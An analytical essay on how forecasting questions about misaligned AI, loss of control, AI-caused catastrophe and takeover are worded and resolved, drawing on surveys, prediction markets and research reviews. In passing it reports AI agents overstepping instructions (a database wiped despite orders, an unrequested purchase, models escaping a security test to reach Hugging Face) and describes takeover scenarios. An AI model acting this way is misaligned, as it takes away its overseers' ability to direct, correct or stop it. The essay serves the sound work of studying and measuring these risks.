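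Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths* deliberately counts such crimes, depending on how much of the planning the AI did. If a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the details to it, the event qualifies. If the AI was only a research assistant with no overall control of the plan, it does not. The same rule applies to faked videos and libel. A campaign that people start but an AI largely leads counts, but one in which people use the AI like Photoshop does not. Anything in between resolves N/A, which cancels the bets. This market would count a large enough fraud that the travel agent's owner had ordered in one sentence, whereas the scam question excludes any scam that a human intended.

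A question writer could avoid judging intent by defining deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in other people. Resolvers could check this from the emails alone. But both versions of the story would qualify, since forty customers believed in flats that did not exist, and a writer interested in misalignment wants to exclude the version with the corrupted list. That seems to require some judgment of apparent intent. "Autonomously" is easier to replace. The writer can state that no person requested, chose or approved the harmful step, which a resolver can check against instructions and approval records.

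### Loss of control

Some writers instead ask whether people can still correct or stop the AI. This avoids the AI's mental states, but writers set very different thresholds for "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions and found no consensus. Some definitions cover only superintelligent systems, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. They also differ on whether they refer to human oversight or to control, and on whether people could ever get control back.

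Two of the definitions came from long consultations among experts and officials. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, used a narrower definition in 2025, which required AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a case counts if people could regain control only with great difficulty. The drafters have since reworded the definition to include cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose control without any system trying to undermine it.

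The travel agency's AI would meet the EU definition, read literally, because the owner could not reliably direct it, but it would not meet the other definition, because she could switch it off after the first complaint. Under the literal reading, the probability of a loss of control by 2030 is close to 100%, because such cases have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the EU market.

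A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has an even broader definition. Any one of several behaviors satisfies it, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and altering safety constraints without authorization. The travel agency's AI would probably qualify for operating beyond its intended scope.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees in place of a single threshold. They searched 130 works for scenarios, found 40 that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

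- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell into the lowest category, which the authors took as a sign that researchers don't use "loss of control" for minor failures. But the list could only include scenarios that someone had written down in detail, and few people write detailed scenarios about minor failures such as a deleted database.

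Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Manifold's loss-of-control market has a threshold of $100 million, so an incident that costs $500 million could resolve that market yes, while Stix and colleagues would classify it as a deviation.

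These categories use one damage estimate for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. In practice, the chart therefore measures cost. An AI trading system that destroys $2 billion in ten minutes, before someone unplugs it, is above the line in dollars but easy to contain. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the review, describes the categories as approximate. That is reasonable for policy terms, but resolution criteria need more precision. A question about loss of control needs its own test of persistence, such as whether the system kept operating for 30 days after its operator first tried to stop it. A fixed test also helps with deadlines, since Stix and colleagues warn that control may be lost so gradually that no one can say when it happened.

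None of these degrees depends on why the system got out of control. Stix and colleagues accept both misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions as triggers. They also exclude human disempowerment from the scheme because they consider it too uncertain, so the scheme doesn't clearly cover a permanent takeover without mass deaths.

### What counts as causing the harm

The causal clause is hardest to apply when people and AI systems both contribute to the harm. Suppose a small group asks an AI model to design a virus, then grows it in a laboratory and releases it. The AI's design was essential to the disaster, but people decided to release the virus. Or suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid misreads its data and cuts the power in midwinter, and people die of cold and in hospitals without electricity. In this case, neither the AI nor any person was trying to cause harm.

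Question writers have worded causation in several ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". A newer dashboard, described in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), requires AI to be "the proximate cause", a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. A deliberate act by someone else often breaks that chain. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which asks about at least a million deaths, excludes deaths from human decisions in which the AI is merely a tool or assistant, giving war as an example. It also requires the AI's actions to be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators". On Metaculus, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode".

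The table applies each clause to the two cases, ignoring the number of deaths and any other conditions.

| Causal clause | Virus designed by AI, released by people | Blackout from an AI error |
|---|---|---|
| "Directly caused by AI" (Forecasting Research Institute, panel) | Unclear, the release came last | Probably yes |
| "Proximate cause" (Forecasting Research Institute, dashboard) | Probably no, a deliberate act intervened | Probably yes |
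| Not a human decision with AI as a tool (Manifold) | No | Yes, unless a person approved the cut |
| Not predictable by the operators (Manifold) | No, if the operators are the attackers | Probably no, the risk is well known |
| AI failure mode (Tamay) | Unclear, the model did as its users asked | Yes |

Forecasters may interpret "directly" differently. One may take it to mean that the AI performed the last important step, which rules out the virus. Another may take it to mean that the disaster would not have happened without the AI, and count the virus if the group could not have designed it alone. A strict version of the first reading could also exclude the blackout, because hospital generators failed after the AI made its mistake.

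The tool exclusion gives a clear answer for the virus, but for the blackout the answer may depend on whether a person approved the power cut. The deaths did not result from a human decision if the AI cut the power itself, but they arguably did if a tired engineer approved the cut on the AI's recommendation. Operators of dangerous systems are likely to require human approval, at least formally, so this detail could decide many real cases.

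Under the foreseeability condition, the more often people warn of a danger, the less likely it is to count when it happens. The market's rules exclude incidents "where operators were aware of the risks but ignored them". Grid operators could hardly claim to be surprised by an AI error, because forecasters already name errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely sources of a major AI disaster. The condition would exclude even a rogue AI if its developer had seen it deceive people in tests and released it anyway to keep up with a competitor. Many people who worry about misalignment describe a similar scenario.

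Although these exclusions are strict, the market's eight traders put a total of 78% on a million deaths by 2100. They may have overlooked the exclusions, but eight people's play-money bets about the end of the century are weak evidence for any conclusion.

"Operators" is also ambiguous in the virus case, since it could mean the attackers or the company that runs the model. The outcome was not unexpected to the attackers, who hoped for deaths, but the company may have thought its safeguards would hold. The term therefore needs a definition, for the same reason that "intended" does.

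### How much catastrophic risk is due to AI

The wording of the causal clause matters most when forecasters estimate how much of the world's catastrophic risk comes from AI. The largest recent effort to estimate this is Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of "more than 10% of the people alive at the ..." of a five-year period within that period. Respondents gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause and another for one directly caused by AI.

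They also gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe, then those from the institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models.

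| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models (AIRO, September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models gave a probability for 2050 three times as high as the one experts gave without a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the two questions similar, but the wording changed from "directly caused" to "proximate cause", the forecasters were different, and the models answered about three months later. The individual models also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, so wording is at most one of several explanations for the difference.

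The institute calculated AI's share of the risk by dividing each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Respondents who gave high shares wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave lower shares disagreed and considered the main non-AI routes substantial risks.

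The two sides may disagree about whether laboratories, armies and power companies will depend on AI for everything important. They may also be interpreting the causal clause differently. "AI will be involved in every catastrophe" implies "AI will cause most of them" only if involvement counts as causation, and the word "directly" seems intended to rule out that reading.

A made-up forecaster shows how much this can matter. She puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, which happens to be the median expert's figure under rapid progress, and divides it among five routes that do not overlap:

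- 3% for an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes
- 1% for an AI error that no one intended
- 4% for a pandemic that people start with a virus designed by AI
- 3% for a war that leaders enter on an AI system's advice
- 4% for catastrophes in which AI plays no part

If only the first two routes count as directly caused by AI, AI's share is 4/15, or 27%. Counting the pandemic too raises the share to 8/15, or 53%, and counting the war as well raises it to 11/15, or 73%. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases, but the share varies by more than the difference between the panel's medians for slow and rapid progress.

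The clause may also account for part of that difference. In the rapid scenario AI is involved in far more of what people do, so someone who counts any involvement would attribute more catastrophes to AI even if wars and pandemics were no more likely than before. We can't tell from the medians how many respondents reasoned this way. The institute also describes the event inconsistently, as "AI-related" in one place and "AI-caused" in another. The pandemic in the example is plainly AI-related, but the two sides might dispute whether AI caused it.

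On Tamay's Metaculus question, which is directly about AI's share, 368 forecasters put that share at 35%. This is close to the panel's figure for slow progress, but the agreement means little because the two wordings may cover different events. "Failure-mode" seems to exclude a virus that an AI model designed exactly as its users asked, while "directly caused by AI" may include it.

An analyst can also use LEAP's scenarios to estimate the danger without a causal clause, by comparing the probability of a catastrophe from any cause under rapid progress with that under slow progress. The difference is the risk that faster progress adds, and no one has to decide whether an AI caused the catastrophe. But this figure is net of any catastrophes that AI prevents, so a forecaster who expects advanced AI to cause one pandemic and prevent another would report no difference. It also combines harm from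 misaligned systems with harm from obedient ones used by terrorists.

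## Choosing the outcome: extinction, collapse, takeover or disempowerment

A question about misaligned AI also has to name an outcome, and most writers choose a harm that someone could measure. Without one, the first coding agent to wipe a database against instructions might resolve the question. Large harms are also easier to judge, because investigators who could dispute for years what an AI was trying to do would probably agree on whether a billion people had died.

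The drawback of asking about deaths is that forecasters have to predict more than misalignment. If AI systems took control of the world against everyone's wishes, the question would still resolve no unless they went on to kill people, which they may have no reason to do. A forecaster who considers such a takeover likely could therefore report a low risk. The deaths might also come decades after anyone could have prevented them, so a question with a deadline can resolve no even if people have already lost control.

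### Counting the dead

McCaslin and colleagues set one of the strictest thresholds. Their main question was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Out of about eight billion people, fewer than one in 1.6 million would survive. This is extinction for practical purposes, but the question can be resolved without confirming that everyone has died.

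Such a low threshold makes the forecast depend partly on how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. An AI that killed all but 100,000 people in remote valleys would not meet it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists the main points on which worried and skeptical forecasters differ, including whether an advanced AI would still find it difficult to kill every living human.

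People can disagree even when the question gives a precise number. The experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, all highly concerned about the subject, put the probability at 17% on average. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which the user lbiii posted in 2024, stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters.

The LEAP panel used a much lower threshold, the death of more than 10% of people within five years (about 800 million people today). The Forecasting Research Institute had already used both thresholds in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median AI expert gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The forecasters'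 beliefs were the same for both questions, but the choice of outcome changed each group's median by a factor of four to six.

A 10% loss need not be permanent, so this threshold includes disasters from which humanity recovers in a few generations. It also misses slow declines. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wondered why an immortal AI would hurry when it could sterilize people gradually. Such a plan might kill nobody for decades. Read literally, the threshold also counts deaths from ordinary causes, which kill nearly 4% of the people alive at any time within five years, so a disaster could meet it by killing fewer than 10%.

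Nobody can reliably convert a forecast for one threshold into a forecast for another. Tamay asked on Metaculus whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The combined probability from 241 forecasts was 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%.

### Extinction or unrecoverable collapse

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics for two months in 2023, an arrangement known as an adversarial collaboration. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that at least one of two conditions begins before 2100 and lasts for a million years without a break:

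- world GDP is below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- the human population is below 1 million

AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, believe the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Although the definition covers a narrow outcome, this test of causation is broad and could count even an AI-designed virus that people release.

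The rules also define a human, mainly as someone descended through live births from the humans of 2022, and they don't count it as a catastrophe if all humans choose to become digital beings. A question based only on the number of living humans would need a similar exception, and its writer would have to decide whether people persuaded by AI systems had really chosen.

No panel can observe the outcome over a million years. A clairvoyant could apply these limits, but getting forecasters to picture the same events still took some effort. One skeptic started at 0.1%, focusing on the million years in the definition. The skeptic raised the forecast to 0.3%, partly after realizing that a disaster could count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220, then lowered it to 0.2%, partly after seeing how extreme the GDP limit was. The skeptic reckoned that an economy more than 99% smaller than today's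 implied that at least 85% of people had died. Other considerations, including warnings from AI developers, also affected the forecast, but some of the changes came from rereading the definition.

The GDP limit also doesn't specify whose production counts. The same study's question about explosive economic growth excludes "production by AI not under the control of humans". If the collapse definition had the same exclusion, it could have covered some takeovers in which the AIs' economy booms and people are left with almost nothing.

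### Disempowerment without a number

AI Impacts set no numerical threshold for the outcome in its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question added a limit of 100 years, and another named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, but all three versions used the same outcome. The researchers wanted to interpret answers to another question, which asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans and gave extinction as an example of the worst outcome, but they could not tell how many respondents had something milder in mind.

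This wording can include a takeover in which nobody dies. But respondents have to decide for themselves which losses of power are as severe as extinction, and a respondent who thinks none are will count little besides extinction.

Researchers still use the phrase. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the AI Impacts question word for word. The title calls the outcome "existential risk", which sounds like the institute's "existential catastrophe" but covers much more. The 10% and the 20% that the concerned group gave in the adversarial collaboration are therefore probabilities of different events.

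### Takeovers that leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the later-verdict test for misaligned successors, commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration that he found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, though his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's. Josh Rosenberg of the institute replied that the main outcome also included collapse.

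Greenblatt answered that the definition still covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default he expected the economy to expand massively and whoever held power to keep some humans around. He described five takeovers that he would call existential catastrophes and that the definition would miss:

- **Violent takeover.** AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but many survive. Humans receive perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a vast digital population.
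- **Captured country.** AIs gain control of an AI lab, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually take it over. Killing large numbers of people is never a good move for them.
- **Legal rights.** AIs negotiate legal rights, compete peacefully and acquire most power and resources through their work.
- **Captives.** AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own, perhaps to gloat, and subject them to things they never agreed to.
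- **Frozen reserve.** AIs kill nearly everyone, leaving fewer than a million alive, and freeze some people to keep their options open. Later they give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

The table applies four of the outcomes to these cases, ignoring deadlines and causation.

| Takeover | 10% dead in five years | Below 5,000 people | Extinction or collapse | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
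|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover | Yes, above about 800 million deaths | No | No | Probably yes |
| Captured country | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Legal rights | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Captives | Not necessarily | Only if they keep very few | Only if they keep very few | Yes, if it lasts |
| Frozen reserve | Yes | Perhaps, if the frozen don't count | No, if humanity recovers | Probably yes |

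Greenblatt acknowledged that people might not consider the captured country or the legal rights case so bad, because everyone alive could have a full life with reasonable resources. He counts them because AIs that do not represent human interests end up with most of the resources in the cosmos. Two forecasters could agree on every event in such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe because their values differ, and no threshold would remove that disagreement.

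If Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction or collapse, two forecasters can give that outcome the same probability while disagreeing widely about takeover. A forecaster who accepts that fraction and gives takeover a probability of 40% reports 10%. So does one who gives takeover only 10% but expects every takeover to end that way.

Something similar happened in the study itself when the participant with the highest forecast lowered it from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that do not immediately kill everyone. In one of these, AIs preserve humans to trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively gave such takeovers 10%. The results show this change as a fall in risk, although the participant had not become more hopeful about who would end up in charge.

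### Why the institute accepted a narrower outcome

The institute originally wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is based on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Rosenberg said that after a few expert interviews and some discussion, the team could not find satisfying resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or, especially, for "destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

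Unrecoverable dystopia and lost potential are hard to resolve. To call a society an unrecoverable dystopia, a resolver would have to find that it is terrible and will never improve. To establish lost potential, they would have to compare the actual future with a better one that never happened. Resolvers can apply limits on population and GDP without making that comparison.

The team's concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. Rosenberg thought the forecasts supported their view, since the concerned participants put a lot of probability on the narrow outcome. Greenblatt accepted that this group seemed to disagree with him.

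A separate survey in the study partly supports the advisers. The median concerned participant gave 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 and 3% to AI causing it by accident or as a side effect. The same group thought extinction was more likely than mass death with survivors, giving 5% to a disaster that leaves less than half the 2023 population alive but does not end in extinction.

The survey did not list takeover as an outcome. Its most favorable outcome requires powerful AI in use, a population at least half as large as in 2023, and average life satisfaction above 8 out of 10 in the median country. A comfortable world under AI rule would meet these conditions, though Greenblatt might call it an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median for this outcome was 38%, and no one can tell how much of that probability was for worlds where people lose power.

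Rosenberg also cited a check that used a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics, so the two sides were not just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive. The check does not cover takeovers in which hardly anyone dies.

### The year when AI displaces humans

The institute did ask one question about takeover, because some participants and early readers saw that as the main danger. Respondents gave the year, if any, in which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI would also need at least as large a power advantage over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never",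 which suggests they thought displacement less than 50% likely by any date.

Greenblatt asked whether this would include people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, people who slowly enhance themselves until they become AIs, and people who carefully select aligned AIs to succeed them. Rosenberg agreed that the wording allows good outcomes with AI advisers and is ambiguous about mergers. He called the question "highly imperfect" and asked for better proposals. Some participants had said they did not necessarily regard displacement as bad.

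The concerned group's median participant expected displacement by 2045 but gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of only 20%, so 2045 is not the group's date for catastrophe. The answers are consistent with participants welcoming many of the futures they had in mind, or with those futures being bad in ways that the collapse definition does not count.

The skeptics' late date is also hard to interpret. Their median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90%, where "powerful" meant better than humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Some argued that important tasks would still need people, or that AI would remain a tool. Others thought that humans and AI might gradually merge in a way that did not fit the questions. Rosenberg took the 405-year gap as a sign that the groups expect the future to unfold in very different ways. He is probably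 right, but the size of the gap is less reliable, because with so few skeptics and three answers of "never", the median could change a lot if one or two people read the question differently.

Greenblatt suggested asking about capability instead, for example when AIs would be as far beyond today's humans as humans are beyond field mice. He also suggested asking when a civilization would harness more than 1% of the sun's yearly energy output, assuming it wanted vast amounts of energy. Rosenberg found these questions useful but did not think they measured takeover, since very capable AIs might remain under human control.

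He was more interested in Greenblatt's test of power, which asks whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. AIs could meet this test without killing anyone, but a resolver would have to judge what they could do without seeing them do it. A benevolent AI guardian would also meet it. Greenblatt excluded such cases by adding his condition about misaligned successors, and he regretted that the definition had to be so complex.

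### Asking about several outcomes

A count of deaths gives a clear threshold but misses the quiet takeovers that some people fear most. "Disempowerment" can include them, but it leaves each respondent to set the threshold. Writers can recover some of the lost ground by measuring particular kinds of disempowerment. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question that resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of the following:

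- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for over a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or more
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or more
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

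The superforecasters found this question more than twice as informative as the one about power-seeking (3.55% against 1.59%). It still covers only part of what people fear, since an AI that secretly controlled a government but left bank accounts and elections alone would not seem to qualify. It would also seem to include a government that deliberately used AI to freeze its opponents' accounts.

No single outcome is both clear and complete, so a survey should ask about several side by side. In the adversarial collaboration, the median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. For a world in which people use AI to make life miserable, such as a global surveillance state, the medians were 2% in the concerned group and 4% among the skeptics. A single question about existential catastrophe would not have shown that the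 skeptics considered the second outcome more likely than the concerned group did.

The institute made its outcomes mutually exclusive, so each person's probabilities should add up to 100%. A survey could instead ask for the probability of a takeover, and then for the probabilities of 10% of people dying, collapse and extinction if a takeover happens. This would distinguish the forecaster who puts takeover at 40% from the one who puts it at 10%, even though both give the same figure for extinction or collapse. "Takeover" would remain vague, but the later questions would keep their clear limits. The questionnaire would be longer, and respondents might spend less time on each answer. A survey with room for only one addition could split the institute's most favorable outcome in two, based on whether people could still remove the AIs from power.

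## Deciding who judges the outcome, and rehearsing the judgment on known incidents

Even when the condition and outcome are carefully worded, someone has to decide whether an event meets them, so forecasters have to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a disaster caused by a misaligned AI at 1%. She thinks the resolver has an 80% chance of recognizing such a disaster if it happens, and a 3% chance of mistaking something else for one if it doesn't, perhaps a crime or an ordinary breakdown. Her forecast should be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 3.8%, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from the chance that the resolver wrongly says yes. When the event is rare, a small change in how reliable she thinks the resolver is can move the forecast more than a large change in how dangerous she thinks AI is.

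### Reports, creators and councils

Many questions let press reports decide the outcome. The question by McCaslin and colleagues about shutting down a power-seeking AI did not name a resolver, and the version on Manifold added the condition that "credible sources report" the shutdown. Reporters can confirm a shutdown by asking the company, but they depend mostly on the developer's disclosures to learn what the AI was trying to do, and those may be late or incomplete.

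In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, for example, models escaped from an internal security test at OpenAI and reached Hugging Face's systems. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, a commentary from the arbitration provider JAMS, describes the sequence of events, the extent of the harm and the parties' responsibilities as still under investigation. In September 2026 the newsletter *AI #185* reported that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier incident, and that knowing about it changed the interpretation of the timeline in key ways. Anyone who had resolved a question about the hack in August would have relied on an account that left out the earlier incident.

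Rules can also commit a market to an early figure that is later revised. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post about prediction markets, describes a Kalshi market on the size of the Oscars' television audience. Kalshi had promised to resolve it when a major news source published the number. The *New York Times* published a preliminary figure within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept to the first.

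On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it, and that person at least knows what the question was meant to cover. A careful creator can also settle many cases in advance, as in Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*. The creator promised to use "best judgement" and explained the standards for it. About 90% certainty would be enough, and a model's written intention to resist would be excellent evidence if the model acted on it. A chatbot that begged its user not to switch it off would not count, nor would resistance in a simulation or in a study designed to provoke it. If the motive was unclear, the question would resolve no, as it would for a military drone known only to have attacked its operator. The market resolved no at the end of 2024.

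Most creators write much less, so traders have to guess a stranger's opinions. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* requires a direct link between each incident and a problem with an AI system or its misuse. One trader predicted that nothing would ever qualify, which would "say more about the resolver than the question." Creators can also resolve a question wrongly. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* asks for the main cause of a future catastrophe from advanced general AI. It resolved before any such catastrophe had happened, and a moderator reopened it after finding no "consensus of authoritative sources" that a disaster had occurred.

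A writer can instead name an expert or a panel to judge the outcome. One question by McCaslin and colleagues resolves yes if, by 2030, Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that an AI meeting his definition of an advanced, planning, strategically aware system exists. If he is unavailable, a panel decides. Their question about deceptive AI has three possible judges. It resolves yes if an inquiry reports that an AI may have deceived its developers or deployers, if a panel concludes that an AI concealed its plans while doing $10,000 of damage, or if a top lab reports deception by one of its own state-of-the-art models. A lab could meet the third condition without any incident, by reporting deception it found in a routine test.

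Developers and testing organizations usually know more than a panel, but they may be answering a different question. *Request for comments on AI related prediction market ideas* drafts a market on whether the first general AI's makers will prioritize corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. The market would resolve based on how the makers describe their safety approach, but they could describe it truthfully and still have failed to build a corrigible system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one of the strongest near-term points of disagreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Such a test can show that a model can do these things, but not that it would do them for its own purposes.

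*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, assigns many of its questions to a "resolution council", which would make a best estimate where no other source exists. This suits a question such as when AI will generate most of the design in 15% of new US patents, because the council could examine a sample. A council may be less useful for judging how much risk of extinction comes from the first training run of a certain size, according to the list, because it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". A council judging an AI's goals would have the same problem unless the developer gave it the logs and access to the model. The rules should specify what evidence the council will see and how it should rule if the developer refuses.

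### Language models as writers and resolvers

Writers can't anticipate every borderline case, so some people have proposed leaving the job to language models, which can list pages of such cases. Astral Codex Ten found this the most interesting proposal in the field, but expected that a model would eventually hallucinate a rule.

The system built by Bosse and colleagues needed heavy filtering to get down to three annulments in a sample of 100 questions. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents graded every draft and kept only those with the top grade for quality, for lack of ambiguity and for resolvability. After duplicates were removed, about one draft in nine was left. Expert forecasters then read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 of them, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. This is higher than the annulment rate of about 4%, although both samples are too small for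 the difference to mean much. The rates may differ because an ambiguity does no damage unless the ambiguous event happens. Writers of questions about misalignment can't count on avoiding such events, because most real incidents so far have been borderline.

The same team had language models resolve the questions. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each one, and the team used another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when they disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the results found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were answers to questions the agents should have annulled. The estimated error rate was 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Models have improved since then, so the rate today may be lower.

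For questions about misalignment, the pattern of errors matters more than the error rate. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from Claude. In a dispute about an AI's motives, the right answer may often be that nobody can tell, and a resolver that almost never gives this answer will make confident rulings on very little evidence. The agents also had trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, since a search that finds nothing proves little. An incident that a developer kept quiet would be hard to rule out for the same reason.

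The prompt affected the rulings too. Two of the Gemini agents had identical prompts and disagreed on 70 questions. The third, which had a different prompt, disagreed with each of them on at least 100. If a rewritten prompt changes rulings about trade statistics and court dates, it will probably change more rulings about whether an AI "autonomously" manipulated someone. Organizers who plan to use a language model as the judge should publish its prompt with the question.

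### Predicting a later vote

When no source can settle a question, organizers can use intersubjective resolution: they ask a panel to vote on the answer later and score today's forecasts against the vote. Polymarket, another large prediction market, uses a version of this for outcomes in general. Holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and the losing side forfeits money to the winners, so each voter tries to predict how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten reports that voters usually converge on the correct answer because it is the obvious choice. It is less clear what they would converge on if the question were whether an AI had a goal of its own.

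In the first LEAP survey, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would vote for each scenario at that time as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The report first presented these shares as probabilities, as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

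Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist may be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another may be 99% sure, but both will answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning.

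A panelist's beliefs can also produce different answers. Suppose she gives rapid progress a probability of 20%. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because they are easily impressed or read the scenario differently. She could answer 15%, which is the most likely share, or 30%, which is the average share she expects (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%). She could also answer 20% if she misreads the question as asking for her own probability. Her best answer is 30% if the organizers score answers by squared error and 15% if they use absolute error.

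Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, defended the method in replies to Bouchard, writing in a personal capacity. Murphy argued that nobody can look up which scenario best matches the world, so without a vote the organizers could not reward accurate answers. Murphy also cited research on the wisdom of crowds, and said the results could still be called probabilities if the report added that they concerned the "best matching" scenario.

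That defence works if the panel is nearly unanimous in 2030 and panelists today report the average share they expect. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability of 20%, and expects everyone to recognize it if it comes, will then answer 20%. But if panelists report the likeliest share instead, near-unanimity moves their answers further from their probabilities. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. A respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely and reports the likeliest share will answer 100%.

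The panel may be far from unanimous. Bouchard described the slow scenario as general AI or close to it, and Murphy replied that some people took the opposite view, that the world had already reached that scenario. They were all looking at the same AI systems in the same year.

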